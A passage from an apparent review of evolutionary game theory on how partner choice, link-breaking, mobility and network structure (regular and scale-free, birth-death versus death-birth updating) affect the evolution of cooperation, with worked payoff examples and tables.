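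*The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Bergstrom, 2003) introduced an index that helps to explain this pattern. The index is the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the probability that a defector's partner does. In the fixed-r model, it is always r. When players choose between two candidates, it is 2x(1 − x), which reaches one half when the types are equally common and approaches zero when either is rare. Partner choice therefore does little to help the first few cooperators or to protect against the first few defectors.

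Izquierdo and colleagues' rule is also at odds with the defectors' interests, since they too do better with a cooperator. If both types pick a cooperator whenever they can, each meets one with the same probability, y = 1 − (1 − x)^k, and

f_C − f_D = y(R − T) + (1 − y)(S − P).

The game is then still a prisoner's dilemma, and defection wins. A cooperator that searches for good partners needs a way to turn away defectors that are searching for it.

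Izquierdo and colleagues also study players who choose partners of the opposite type. As k grows, a cooperator's payoff approaches S and a defector's approaches T, so the type that earns more in mixed pairs does better, even in an infinite population.

The effect appears even in the prisoner's delight with R = 4, S = 2, T = 3 and P = 1. If players look at three candidates and pick one of the opposite type if there is one, cooperators decline whenever they make up between 21% and 79% of the population, and settle at 21%. They decline because cooperators mostly meet defectors and earn 2, while defectors mostly meet cooperators and earn 3.

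### Links that last and links that break

Individuals who cannot inspect a partner in advance may still be able to leave a bad one. Cooperators and defectors both have a reason to leave defectors. A link between two cooperators suits both, a link between a cooperator and a defector suits only the defector, and a link between two defectors suits neither.

Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, call their model of this process active linking. Each type has a propensity to form links, α. A link between an individual of type i and one of type j forms at the rate α_iα_j and breaks at the rate γ_ij. Over time, the share of possible links of each kind that exist at any moment settles at

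φ_ij = α_iα_j / (α_iα_j + γ_ij).

If links change much faster than strategies, they settle into a steady pattern, and individuals collect payoffs from it. The population then evolves as if everyone played everyone else, with each payoff multiplied by the fraction of possible links of that kind that exist.

Pacheco and colleagues analyse a donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5. Cooperators and defectors both have a linking propensity of 0.4, so all links form at a rate of 0.16.

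| Player and partner | Breaking rate | Share of links that exist | Payoff per link | Effective payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with cooperator | 0.10 | 62% | R = 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Cooperator with defector | 0.80 | 17% | S = −0.5 | −0.08 |
| Defector with cooperator | 0.80 | 17% | T = 1 | 0.17 |
| Defector with defector | 0.32 | 33% | P = 0 | 0 |

The effective payoffs have the order R > T > P > S, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a coordination game in which each type does best when it is common. A defector still gets twice as much from a cooperating partner as a cooperator does, but it keeps so few of these partners that it earns less in total. According to the formula for the stag hunt's threshold, cooperators do better than defectors once they make up more than 37% of the population. In simulations with 100 individuals that started with half cooperators, cooperation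 almost always took over, whereas it could not when everyone was permanently linked to everyone else.

Full cooperation is stable when r > c/b, where r is now 1 − φ_CD/φ_CC, the relative shortage of mixed links. In the example r is 0.73, well above the required 0.5. The inequality has the same form as Hamilton's rule, but here rare cooperators cannot invade even when it holds, because they have hardly anyone to form lasting links with.

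The same linking rates change a snowdrift game with b = 1 and c = 0.8 so that cooperation wins from any starting point. Active linking removes the temptation to defect, but a cooperator still earns less than a defector it meets, since the effective S is 0.03 and the effective T is 0.17. The new game is therefore the prisoner's delight in the classification used here, although Pacheco and colleagues call it a harmony game.

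The benefit of dropping defectors also depends on how easily links form. If links between cooperators last twice as long as mixed ones, Pacheco and colleagues' formula gives r = 1/(2 + θ), where θ is the rate at which links form multiplied by the lifetime of a link between cooperators. Cooperation then requires b > 3c when θ = 1 and b > 10c when θ = 8. When links form quickly and last long, almost all possible links exist at any moment, so a defector soon replaces the partners it loses.

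These results assume that success depends on total payoff, which rewards cooperators for having more partners. With b = 3, c = 1 and the linking rates in the table, cooperators take over if their initial share is above 19%. If success depends on the average payoff per link instead, they spread if they start above 17%, but their share stops rising at 73%. A rare defector then does well because almost all its partners cooperate, and having few partners no longer hurts it. *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma* (Yoshino and Masuda, 2010) also finds that active linking promotes cooperation fairly robustly, including when payoffs are normalised.

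The outcome also depends on how fast links change relative to strategies. The review *Coevolutionary games* (2009) explains that the slower the links change, the closer the outcome is to that of a fixed network.

*Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, 2026) studies a donation game in which individuals can cooperate to any degree from 0 to 1. The strength of a link is the average of the two partners' levels of cooperation, and it adjusts immediately when those levels change. Individuals move towards their neighbours' levels, more strongly towards those of neighbours who earn more, until everyone cooperates to the same degree. When levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at the start, the adjustable network ends up with much more cooperation than a fully connected one if b is greater than about 3c. Below that, the difference is negligible.

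The number follows from their payoff equations. If the average level of cooperation is m and two individuals cooperate at levels u and v, the more cooperative one earns more when (b − c)m > c(u + v). When both are close to the average, u + v is about 2m, so the condition becomes b > 3c. On the fully connected network, both receive the same help from others, so the more cooperative one always earns less.

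### How quickly to leave

Active linking fixes the rates at which links break. *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* (Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues, 2008) lets individuals' willingness to break them evolve. In its simulations, 1,000 individuals with an average of 30 links each play a prisoner's dilemma. An individual with a defecting partner may swap that link for one to a random neighbour of the partner. If the partner wants to keep the link, or would rather make the swap itself, the one with the higher payoff is more likely to get its way. Each individual's willingness to swap links is a number between 0 and 1, and anyone who imitates a neighbour's strategy also copies this trait.

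With fixed traits, cooperation did better when defectors were slower than cooperators to leave a partner, and worse when they were faster. But even when only defectors changed partners, cooperators did better than on a fixed network. Van Segbroeck and colleagues attribute this to the defectors' constant search for new partners, which leaves some individuals with many more links than others.

When willingness to change partners could evolve, the result depended on the temptation payoff T. Below 1.8, cooperation prevailed quickly and most individuals were soon content with their partners, so this willingness hardly evolved. Between 1.8 and 2.1, cooperators and defectors were closely matched, and both evolved to leave partners faster. Above 2.1, defectors took over and selection for faster leaving weakened. Defectors generally evolved to leave faster than cooperators because no link can satisfy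 both a defector and its partner.

Van Segbroeck and colleagues conclude that loyalty is an evolutionary disadvantage for both individuals and groups. Their model supports this only for loyalty to defectors, since cooperators never want to leave one another. It also makes leaving easy, because players immediately replace every broken link and searching does not reduce their payoff.

Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, study players who can both retaliate and leave. Pairs play a repeated donation game, which continues after each round with probability δ unless one player leaves. Players without a partner are matched at random and know nothing about each other's past. The simulations used populations of 100 and allowed a very wide range of strategies to evolve. Across benefits of 1 to 6 times the cost and values of δ from 0.01 to 0.95, the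 option to leave raised average cooperation by 42% and did not lower cooperation for any combination of the two. Graser and colleagues caution that the exact percentage depends on the range of benefits they chose.

The increase is surprising, because leaving also helps defectors. If everyone cooperated from the first round, a mutant could defect, leave and do the same to its next partner, earning b every time. A population that always starts by cooperating therefore cannot be in equilibrium. A population can be in equilibrium if, for example, its members defect in the first round, cooperate from then on, and leave any partner that defects after the first round.

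A player using this strategy among others who do the same earns δ(b − c) per round on average. A player who always defects gets nothing in the first round with each partner and b in the second, if there is one, before the partner leaves, which averages δb/(1 + δ) per round. Cooperators do better if δ > c/(b − c), which is 1/2 when b = 3 and c = 1. If they punished defectors by staying and defecting forever, δ would only need to exceed c/b, or 1/3. Leaving is the weaker punishment against a lone defector because it frees the defector to exploit someone else.

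Once defectors are more common, leaving has the advantage. Cooperators stay together, so players looking for a new partner are increasingly likely to be defectors, who mostly meet one another. Leaving also helps cooperation get started. In a population where everyone defects, players who defect and leave earn as much as the rest and may take over by chance. A mutant that stays after the first round, and cooperates if its partner has stayed too, can then invade. Graser and colleagues found that populations escaped from universal defection faster when players could leave.

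*Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity* (2026) gives simulated players a memory of each partner's behaviour. Players with too many links cut some, starting with the partners who have defected most, and each further defection makes a cut more likely. The density of the network settles after a few turns, so later differences in payoffs come mainly from which partners players keep, not from the number of links.

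Experiments with people also suggest that who meets whom matters. Junikka, Molleman and colleagues (2017), in *Assortment, but not knowledge of assortment, affects cooperation and individual success*, found that assortment affected cooperation in human groups, but knowing about it did not. *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions* (2026) examines a game in which players contribute money that benefits their neighbours in a network and can change their links. The time players took to decide was associated with both their later cooperation and their choice of links. This association may help predict who will leave, but it does not show how much cooperation the ability to leave creates.

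### Moving away from defectors

Animals may avoid defectors by moving elsewhere. *Sharp thresholds limit the benefit of defector avoidance in cooperation on networks* (Fahimipour, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) models individuals that live in patches of habitat, play a snowdrift game with random members of their own patch, and can move along links to other patches. Defectors move at a constant rate. Cooperators leave after defectors have exploited them several times in a row.

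Avoiding defectors makes no difference until the patches are sufficiently well connected. Fahimipour and colleagues illustrate this with two identical patches, payoffs of R = 3, S = 2, T = 5 and P = 0.2, and cooperators who leave after three bad encounters in a row. If the link between the patches is weaker than 7.56, both end up with 47% cooperators, the same as an isolated patch, because as many cooperators arrive in each identical patch as leave. Above 7.56, this balance is unstable, and a small difference between the patches grows until cooperators form a majority in one and have largely left the other.

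In larger networks, the threshold depends on how the patches are connected. With the same payoffs, a single patch with 15 links of strength 1 is enough to make the uniform state unstable. In simulations of 1,000 networks with 100 patches each, cooperators became the majority in well-connected patches, but the two types were about equally common in the most central ones.

Cooperators benefit from being slow to leave. If they leave after a single bad encounter, their departure rate is proportional to the share of defectors, so it is 3 times as high in a patch with 75% defectors as in one with 25%. If they wait for three in a row, it is 27 times as high. They then mostly stay in good patches and leave bad ones, which allows differences between patches to grow. Fahimipour and colleagues show that leaving after the first bad encounter never produces such differences in their example, and that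 more patient cooperators need less connectivity. This is compatible with Van Segbroeck and colleagues' finding that speed is beneficial, because their individuals drop one defector and keep their other partners, whereas an animal that changes patches also leaves its cooperating neighbours.

The mechanism requires that cooperators and defectors already coexist in every patch, so Fahimipour and colleagues' proof rules it out for the prisoner's dilemma. Movement can still help cooperators in that game in other ways, as *Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game* reports. In *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics*, assortment arises because cooperators and defectors differ in how strongly they stick together. Selection within groups works against cooperators, but they can still increase in the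 whole population if the assortment is strong enough. The tendency to stick together also evolves, and in the simulations neither it nor the share of cooperators reaches a steady level.

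## Networks in which everyone has the same number of partners

Assortment can arise even when nobody chooses a partner. On a fixed network, individuals play only with their neighbours and offspring settle next to their parents, so individuals of the same type end up side by side. Doebeli and Hauert review simulations of prisoner's dilemmas on grids in which cooperators survive by forming compact clusters. Cooperators inside a cluster mostly meet one another, and defectors can exploit only those on its edge.

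However, neighbours also compete for the same places on the network, so a cooperator may help the individuals most likely to displace it, whatever the size of the population.

The simplest case is a regular network, in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, k. On a ring k is 2, and on a square grid it is usually 4. Two update rules are common:

- **Birth-death:** an individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.
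- **Death-birth:** a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness.

In a large well-mixed population, the order makes almost no difference. On a network, it can decide whether cooperation has any chance.

### One inequality for many structures

Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, prove that under weak selection, cooperators are on average more common than defectors if

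σR + S > T + σP.

The structure coefficient σ depends on the population's structure and size, the update rule and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. Rearranging gives

σ(R − P) > T − S.

The advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection, R − P, multiplied by σ, must exceed the defector's advantage over the cooperator when the two meet, T − S. The condition for small well-mixed populations, (N − 2)(R − P) > N(T − S), is the special case σ = (N − 2)/N.

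The four payoffs reduce to two differences because of a symmetry. Under weak selection, small changes in payoffs have proportional effects, so the condition must be that a weighted sum of R, S, T and P exceeds zero. Swapping the names "cooperator" and "defector" exchanges R with P and S with T, and it must also reverse the result. R and P therefore have equal and opposite weights, and so do S and T. The ratio between the two pairs of weights is σ.

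The theorem has three conditions besides weak selection:

- The probabilities of births and deaths change smoothly with payoffs when selection is close to zero.
- The update rule treats the two strategies alike, apart from their payoffs.
- Cooperators are not at a disadvantage in a game where S is 1 and the other payoffs are 0. This fixes the direction of the inequality.

Tarnita and colleagues also assume that an individual's payoff is the total or average over its encounters. The theorem covers any mutation rate, but it determines only which strategy is more common on average. The two strategies may still coexist in a stable mixture, or the population may get stuck in one of two states.

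The inequality seems to make the defector's lead an obstacle to cooperation in every population. But T − S is the sum of greed, fear and R − P, so the condition is equivalent to

(σ − 1)(R − P) > (T − R) + (P − S).

If σ is 1, only greed and fear matter. If σ is greater than 1, increasing R − P while greed and fear stay the same helps cooperators, even though it widens the defector's lead. Raising b in the donation game increases R − P in this way. The same change harms cooperators only if σ is less than 1, as in a small well-mixed population.

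### The values of σ

For large regular networks with rare mutation, the main update rules give these results:

| Update rule | σ | Condition for cooperation in the donation game |
|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | 1 | Never |
| Pairwise comparison: a random individual compares its payoff with a random neighbour's and may copy it | 1 | Never |
| Imitation: a random individual keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, with chances proportional to fitness | (k + 3)/(k + 1) | b/c > k + 2 |
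| Death-birth | (k + 1)/(k − 1) | b/c > k |

A large well-mixed population also has σ = 1.

In the donation game, R − P is b − c and T − S is b + c. If σ is greater than 1, cooperation therefore requires

b/c > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1).

With death-birth updating, the right-hand side is k. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues derived this rule in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006), before the general theorem was known. A benefit of 5 and a cost of 1 satisfy the rule with four neighbours but not with five. The rule has the form of Hamilton's rule, rb > c, with r = 1/k, and Doebeli and Hauert interpret 1/k as a rare cooperator's average relatedness to its neighbours.

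Other prisoner's dilemmas can require a larger σ. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, each player earns 2 more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, but a defector earns 5 more than the cooperator it meets. Cooperation therefore needs σ > 2.5. Death-birth updating gives σ = 3 on a large ring, 2 with three neighbours and 1.67 with four, so only the ring meets this condition.

The five games with R = 4 and P = 1 have these requirements on large networks:

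| Game | T − S | σ must exceed | Cooperation favoured under death-birth | Cooperation favoured under birth-death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1.67 | With 2 or 3 neighbours | No |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 1 | Yes | No, a tie |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 1 | Yes | No, a tie |
| Prisoner's delight | 1 | 0.33 | Yes | Yes |
| Harmony | −1 | No minimum | Yes | Yes |

Networks can also help a population settle on the better of two conventions. If a stag is worth 10 to each hunter and a hare is worth 6, R − P is 4 and T − S is 6. Hare hunting is more common in a large well-mixed population, but death-birth updating favours stag hunting when each player has up to four neighbours, because σ then exceeds 6/4, or 1.5.

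In smaller populations, the exact value for death-birth updating is

σ = [(k + 1)N − 4k] / [(k − 1)N].

This exceeds 1 only if N > 2k, so a network cannot help cooperators in the donation game if everyone is linked to half the population or more. If everyone has four neighbours, b/c must exceed 4.26 in a population of 100 and 6 in a population of 20. The prisoner's dilemma that needs σ > 2.5 requires a ring of at least 17 individuals.

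Mutation can weaken the effect of a network by mixing different strategies among neighbours. Tarnita and colleagues simulated a ring of five individuals with death-birth updating and found that σ was 1.27 when each offspring had a 20% chance of receiving a random strategy. With rare mutation, σ would be 1.4.

### Why the update rule matters

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, calculate how often each type has neighbours of its own type. They use pair approximation, which keeps track of neighbouring pairs but ignores the influence of more distant individuals. Under weak selection, clusters form much faster than the overall share of cooperators, x, changes. The chance that a given neighbour is a cooperator settles at

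- [(k − 2)x + 1]/(k − 1) for a cooperator's neighbour, and
- (k − 2)x/(k − 1) for a defector's neighbour.

These formulas make it possible to compare the partners of two individuals who compete for a place.

Under birth-death updating, the composition of the population changes only when a cooperator replaces a neighbouring defector, or the reverse. The two rivals play each other, and on average their partners are:

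| | Cooperator's partners | Defector's partners |
|---|---|---|
| The rival | One defector | One cooperator |
| An additional neighbour of its own type, due to clustering | One cooperator | One defector |
| The remaining k − 2 neighbours | Like a random sample of the population | Like a random sample of the population |

A cooperator and a neighbouring defector have the same mixture of partners. Clustering gives the cooperator an additional cooperating partner, but the defector also has one in the cooperator itself. In the donation game, they therefore receive equal help, and the cooperator's payoff is lower by the kc it gives up to help its k neighbours, however large the benefit b is.

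The same comparison holds for other games. The cooperator loses T − S in its encounter with the rival and gains R − P from clustering. The net gain is (R − T) + (S − P), which depends only on greed and fear. Adding a constant to a column of the payoff matrix therefore has no effect, as in a large well-mixed population. The prisoner's delight and its altered version, in which cooperators win mixed pairs, evolve identically on a large network with birth-death updating, even though rivals always play each other.

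Under death-birth updating, the rivals are two neighbours of the individual that has just died. Suppose one is a cooperator and the other a defector. Both played against the dead individual, and their other k − 2 partners are alike on average, except that clustering gives the cooperator one additional cooperating neighbour and the defector one additional defecting neighbour. The cooperator therefore receives b more than the defector but loses kc by cooperating with its k partners, so it has the advantage if b > kc.

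With b = 5, c = 1 and k = 4, the cooperator leads by 1 under death-birth updating and trails by 4 under birth-death updating. *Spatial effects in social dilemmas* (Hauert, 2006) gives an intuition for this difference. Under birth-death updating, a cooperator has contributed directly to the fitness of the defector it competes with. Under death-birth updating, the competitors for an empty place are usually not neighbours of each other.

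*Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* (Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues, 2013) describes the difference between birth-death and death-birth updating in terms of kin. Clustering lets cooperators benefit from relatives under either rule. Under birth-death updating, an individual is also more likely to die if its neighbours are fit, so cooperators raise their own risk of death by helping, which exactly cancels the benefit of clustering. Under death-birth updating, everyone is equally likely to die.

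Pair approximation is not exact on most networks, but Allen and Nowak (2014) prove the results in *Games on graphs* for finite networks that look the same from every position. They consider random walks that start at a cooperator. When a walk of n steps is extended by one more, the chance that the individual at the end is related to the cooperator drops by an amount proportional to Np − 1, where p is the probability that the n-step walk ends where it began. For walks of zero, one and two steps, p is 1, 0 and 1/k.

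Birth-death updating favours cooperation if a cooperator earns more on average than individuals one step away. Allen and Nowak's formulas turn this into −c(N − 1) − b > 0, which is impossible. Dividing by N − 1 gives −c − b/(N − 1), the same difference as between cooperators and defectors in a well-mixed population. Death-birth updating instead compares a cooperator with individuals two steps away, and the condition becomes

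b(N/k − 2) > c(N − 2),

which approaches b/c > k as N grows.

### Is it the order, or who competes?

Allen and Nowak also consider models in which payoffs affect survival instead of reproduction. If a random individual reproduces and its offspring tends to replace the least fit neighbour, cooperation again requires b/c > k, even though birth comes first. If the least fit members of the whole population tend to die and random neighbours replace them, cooperation is never favoured. Whether birth or death comes first, cooperation benefits in these models when payoffs determine which neighbour of a particular individual reproduces or survives, because those neighbours are two steps apart.

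*Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* concludes more generally that cooperators do better the less an individual's partners and competitors overlap. But under birth-death updating, giving individuals separate large regular networks for playing and for replacement does not help cooperators. Tarnita and colleagues' list of known cases shows that σ remains 1 for any such pair. Allen and Nowak therefore call the usual explanation, that cooperators help their competitors, incomplete.

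Separating the networks so that individuals never play those they may replace does not help, as the table of partners shows. A cooperator no longer helps its rival, but it also loses the additional cooperating partner, which was a neighbour because offspring settle nearby.

Under death-birth updating, cooperation is harder to sustain when the game and replacement networks differ. Cooperators benefit from avoiding rivals only if they can still play the game with their relatives. Suppose everyone has h partners in the game and g neighbours for replacement, of whom l belong to both groups. Cooperation then requires b/c > gh/l. With four neighbours in each network, the threshold is 4 if the networks are identical and 8 if only two neighbours are shared.

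Zukewich and colleagues mix the two orders, using death-birth updating with probability δ and birth-death updating otherwise. The benefit of clustering then counts only in a fraction δ of the updates, while the cost counts in all of them, so cooperation requires

b/c > k/δ,

and σ is (k + δ)/(k − δ). With four neighbours, an even mixture doubles the required b/c from 4 to 8.

Zukewich and colleagues conclude that results for pure birth-death updating are not robust, because mixing in any amount of death-birth updating allows cooperation at some ratio of benefit to cost. This is true, but the change is gradual. If 1% of updates are death-birth, the benefit b must exceed 400 times the cost c, so for most realistic games the result is almost the same as for pure birth-death updating.

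They also prove that, for any mixture, a large regular network never turns a social dilemma in which cooperation is favoured into one in which defection is favoured. Their definition of a social dilemma requires R > P, partner preference and T > S. The proof needs R > P because, with σ at least 1, it makes σ(R − P) at least as large as R − P.

### The replicator equation on a network

The structure coefficient shows which strategy is more common on average, but not how the population changes. For networks with k > 2 and weak selection, Ohtsuki and Nowak find that the expected share of cooperators follows a replicator equation with one additional term:

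dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D + B).

Here f_C and f_D are the average payoffs under random meetings, and B is the cooperators' advantage in local competition. It depends on the update rule:

| Update rule | B |
|---|---|
| Birth-death | [(R − P) + (S − T)] / (k − 2) |
| Death-birth | [(k + 1)(R − P) + (S − T)] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)] |
| Imitation | [(k + 3)(R − P) + 3(S − T)] / [(k + 3)(k − 2)] |

Ohtsuki and Nowak interpret R − P as the effect of assortment and S − T as the effect of spite. Birth-death updating gives them equal weight, while death-birth updating gives assortment k + 1 times as much weight.

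The S − T term under death-birth updating comes from the competitors' games with the individual that died, since the competitors usually do not play each other. If that individual was a cooperator, the competing cooperator earned R from it and the competing defector earned T; if it was a defector, they earned S and P. The equation averages over both cases, and the sum of the two payoff differences, (R − T) + (S − P), equals (R − P) + (S − T). The S − T term therefore reflects greed and fear rather than a direct loss to a rival.

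The network has the same effect on evolution as raising S by B and lowering T by B in a well-mixed population. For the prisoner's dilemma with R = 4, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, this gives:

| Update rule and neighbours | B | Effective S | Effective T | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth, k = 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.25 | Cooperation wins |
| Death-birth, k = 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Neither has an advantage |
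| Death-birth, k = 6 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 4.43 | Defection wins |
| Birth-death, k = 3 | −2 | −2 | 7 | Defection wins |

With three neighbours and death-birth updating, the effective game is the prisoner's delight.

The sign of f_C − f_D + B agrees with the σ rule when cooperators and defectors are equally common, but may not at other frequencies. In a snowdrift game, for example, the σ rule determines whether the stable mixture contains more cooperators or more defectors, while the replicator equation gives the exact proportions.

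### Do networks help in the snowdrift game?

Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that placing the snowdrift game on a grid often reduces cooperation. In a later review, they explain that the grid increases cooperation when the cost of cooperating is low. At moderate costs, there are fewer cooperators than in a well-mixed population, and at high costs cooperators disappear. Hauert and Doebeli found this with different neighbourhood sizes and update rules.

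The shape of the clusters may explain why spatial structure can reduce cooperation in the snowdrift game. Players in this game do best by doing the opposite of their neighbour, so a lone cooperator among defectors gives rise to thin branches of cooperators instead of a compact block. Cooperators on these branches have many defecting neighbours who can exploit them. Hauert also found that spatial structure often reduces cooperation in snowdrift games played in groups.

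Hauert and Miękisz reply that comparing a grid with the standard well-mixed population changes two things at once, because individuals on a grid have fixed neighbours and also play their competitors. They therefore compare the grid with their modified well-mixed population, in which competitors play each other too. The grid always has more cooperators than this baseline.

The simulations used a grid of 100 by 100 individuals with four neighbours each and a selection strength of 0.01. When individuals copied neighbours by comparing payoffs, the grid had fewer cooperators than the standard baseline at high costs, but more than the modified one. Random networks with four neighbours gave results between those of the grid and the standard baseline.

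Hauert and Miękisz also simulated birth-death and death-birth updating. They ran each case 100 times, letting the population settle for 5,000 generations and averaging over the next 5,000. The results broadly agreed with the predictions of pair approximation, which are easy to calculate from Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation. With the standard snowdrift payoffs, a cost ratio r = c/(2b − c) and four neighbours, the predicted shares of cooperators are:

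| r | Well-mixed, competitors do not play | Well-mixed, competitors play | Network, birth-death | Network, death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 17% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0% | 10% | 66% |

At r = 0.7, a network with birth-death updating has a third as many cooperators as the standard population, but the modified population has none.

Hauert and Miękisz tested one family of payoffs, but their reply holds more widely. Under birth-death updating, the network has more cooperators than the modified baseline if

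(k − 1)(R − P) > T − S.

Cooperators survive in the modified population only if (k − 1)(S − P) exceeds T − S. Partner preference means that R > S, so R − P is larger than S − P and the inequality above follows. If no cooperators survive there, the network cannot have fewer cooperators. Under weak selection and pair approximation, the reply is therefore correct for every snowdrift game with partner preference and more than two neighbours.

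The network can have fewer cooperators than the modified baseline if cooperators earn more against defectors than against each other (S > R). With R = 2, S = 5, T = 10, P = 1 and four neighbours per player, the network has 17% cooperators and the modified baseline has 19%.

For death-birth updating, Hauert and Miękisz use the standard baseline, since the competitors tend not to play each other. The network then has more cooperators if

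(k + 1)(R − P) > T − S.

With their payoffs, the network always raises the share of cooperators, but this is not true of every snowdrift game. If R = 4, S = 2, T = 20 and P = 1, a network in which everyone has four neighbours lowers the share from 5.9% to 4.1%. This can happen only if a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two cooperators. If 2R ≥ T + S, then T − S is at most 2(R − S), which is less than 2(R − P) in a snowdrift game because S > P, so the network always raises the share of cooperators.

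The right baseline depends on the question. The modified baseline isolates the effect of clustering, because competitors play each other in both populations. It would also describe a population whose members received new neighbours before every update but still competed with those they played. The standard baseline shows what would happen if mixing also separated partners from competitors. At r = 0.7, mixing a birth-death population in this way would triple the share of cooperators. Hauert and Doebeli's original finding describes the practical effect of such mixing, and the reply does not refute it.

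Zukewich and colleagues also appear to contradict that finding when they conclude that structure never inhibits cooperation under weak selection, even in the snowdrift game. But they compare the two strategies' fixation probabilities, not the number of cooperators in a stable mixture. A birth-death network makes the majority strategy in the mixture more common, so when cooperators are in the minority it can greatly reduce their number without changing which strategy is favoured.

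Zukewich and colleagues add that space may harm cooperation when selection is strong or the update rule is different. The simulations match the formulas at a selection strength of 0.01, but this does not show what happens in those cases.

### Strong selection and human behaviour

The rule b/c > k applies to many networks, but only under weak selection. According to Allen and Nowak, other researchers have proved it for all finite regular networks and for infinite grids in three or more dimensions.

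When selection is strong, exact results exist only for very simple networks. On a large ring with death-birth updating, where fitness equals the payoff from the game, Allen and Nowak give the condition

R(R + S) > P(P + T).

With R = 3, S = 0, T = 7 and P = 1, the left side is 9 and the right side is 8, so strong selection favours cooperation. Weak selection does not, because σ(R − P) = 6 is less than T − S = 7. For more complicated networks, Allen and Nowak cite extensive simulations in which the effect of space depended on the game and the update rule in ways that no simple law describes.

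People may also change their behaviour by comparing their payoffs with their own aspirations instead of with other people's payoffs. Under this rule, in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*, σ is 1 under weak selection for a large class of population structures of any size. A network in this class would give cooperators no advantage in the donation game, whatever the number of neighbours.

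Experiments offer some evidence about which models apply. Allen and Nowak review some in which people played matrix games with their neighbours and could see the neighbours' strategies and payoffs. Fixed networks did little to help cooperation, but networks in which people could choose their partners helped it significantly. To explain the disappointing results on fixed networks, Allen and Nowak suggest that people may not update their behaviour in a way that supports cooperation, that they may experiment too often, or that the benefits may have been too small to satisfy b/c > k.

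David Rand, Martin Nowak and colleagues tested the last possibility in an experiment published in 2014 and found that people on fixed networks could maintain stable cooperation when b/c exceeded the number of neighbours. This fits the rule but does not show that people behave as death-birth updating assumes. The players faced the same neighbours repeatedly, so they could also respond to how those neighbours had treated them.

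## Networks in which some have more partners than others

In most real networks, a few individuals have many more partners than the rest and so play more games. A model therefore has to specify whether success depends on the total payoff from all games (added payoffs) or the average per game (averaged payoffs). This choice can determine which strategy wins on an uneven network. On a regular network, where everyone has the same number of partners, it changes only the strength of selection, because every total is the same multiple of the corresponding average.

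### A star worked by hand

The simplest uneven network is a star, in which one individual, the hub, is linked to all the others, the leaves, which are linked only to the hub. Suppose the individuals in a star with five leaves play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. The hub and four leaves cooperate, and one leaf defects.

| | Games played | Added payoff | Averaged payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating hub | 5 | 4 × 2 − 1 = 7 | 1.4 |
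| Defecting leaf | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Each cooperating leaf | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The hub earns 4 less than the defecting leaf when the two play each other. When payoffs are added, the hub's other four games more than make up for this, so the leaf will tend to copy the hub. If payoffs are averaged instead, the hub scores lower than the leaf and may copy it. In a star with n leaves, one of which defects, the hub's total is 2n − 3, which exceeds the defector's 3 if there are at least four leaves, but its average is 2 − 3/n, which is always below 3.

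A defecting hub surrounded by cooperators does even better at first, with a total of 15. But it then loses 3 for each leaf that copies it, whereas a cooperating hub gains 3. Partner preference produces this difference, and a large number of partners magnifies it. In a larger network, a defecting hub whose neighbours have copied it may later copy a more successful cooperator.

Cooperators have no such rescue in an isolated star, where the defector's higher payoff in a mixed pair can decide the outcome. In the prisoner's delight with R = 3, S = 1, T = 2 and P = 0, a defecting hub earns 2 from each cooperating leaf, and each of these leaves earns 1. If payoffs are summed and individuals copy only neighbours who earn more, the hub stays ahead until the last leaf has switched, so a single defector at the centre takes over even though nobody gains by defecting. If S were greater than T, as in harmony,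 the hub would earn less than its last cooperating leaf.

### Simulations on scale-free networks

In *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (2006), Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts simulated all three dilemmas with a temptation to defect. They fixed R = 1 and P = 0 and varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, so greed is present when T exceeds 1, and fear when S is negative.

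Santos and colleagues used populations of 10,000 individuals, half of them cooperators at the start. In the baseline, everyone was linked to everyone else. In the other networks, individuals had four partners on average. The number of partners varied only mildly in some of these networks, while others were scale-free, meaning that most individuals had few partners and a few had very many. They built the scale-free networks with the Barabási–Albert model, in which newcomers are more likely to link to individuals who already have many links. The oldest members become hubs and tend to be linked to one another. In a second version, they shuffled the links without changing how many each individual had.

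In each generation, every linked pair played once and individuals added up their payoffs. Each individual then picked a random neighbour and, if that neighbour had earned more, copied its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Santos and colleagues let the population settle for 10,000 generations, measured cooperation over the next 1,000, and averaged the results of 100 runs for each pair of T and S values.

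Even the mildly uneven networks increased cooperation in all three dilemmas. The scale-free networks had a larger effect:

| Dilemma | Everyone linked | Scale-free, shuffled links | Scale-free, linked hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift | The types coexist | Cooperators dominate at every T | Defectors disappear |
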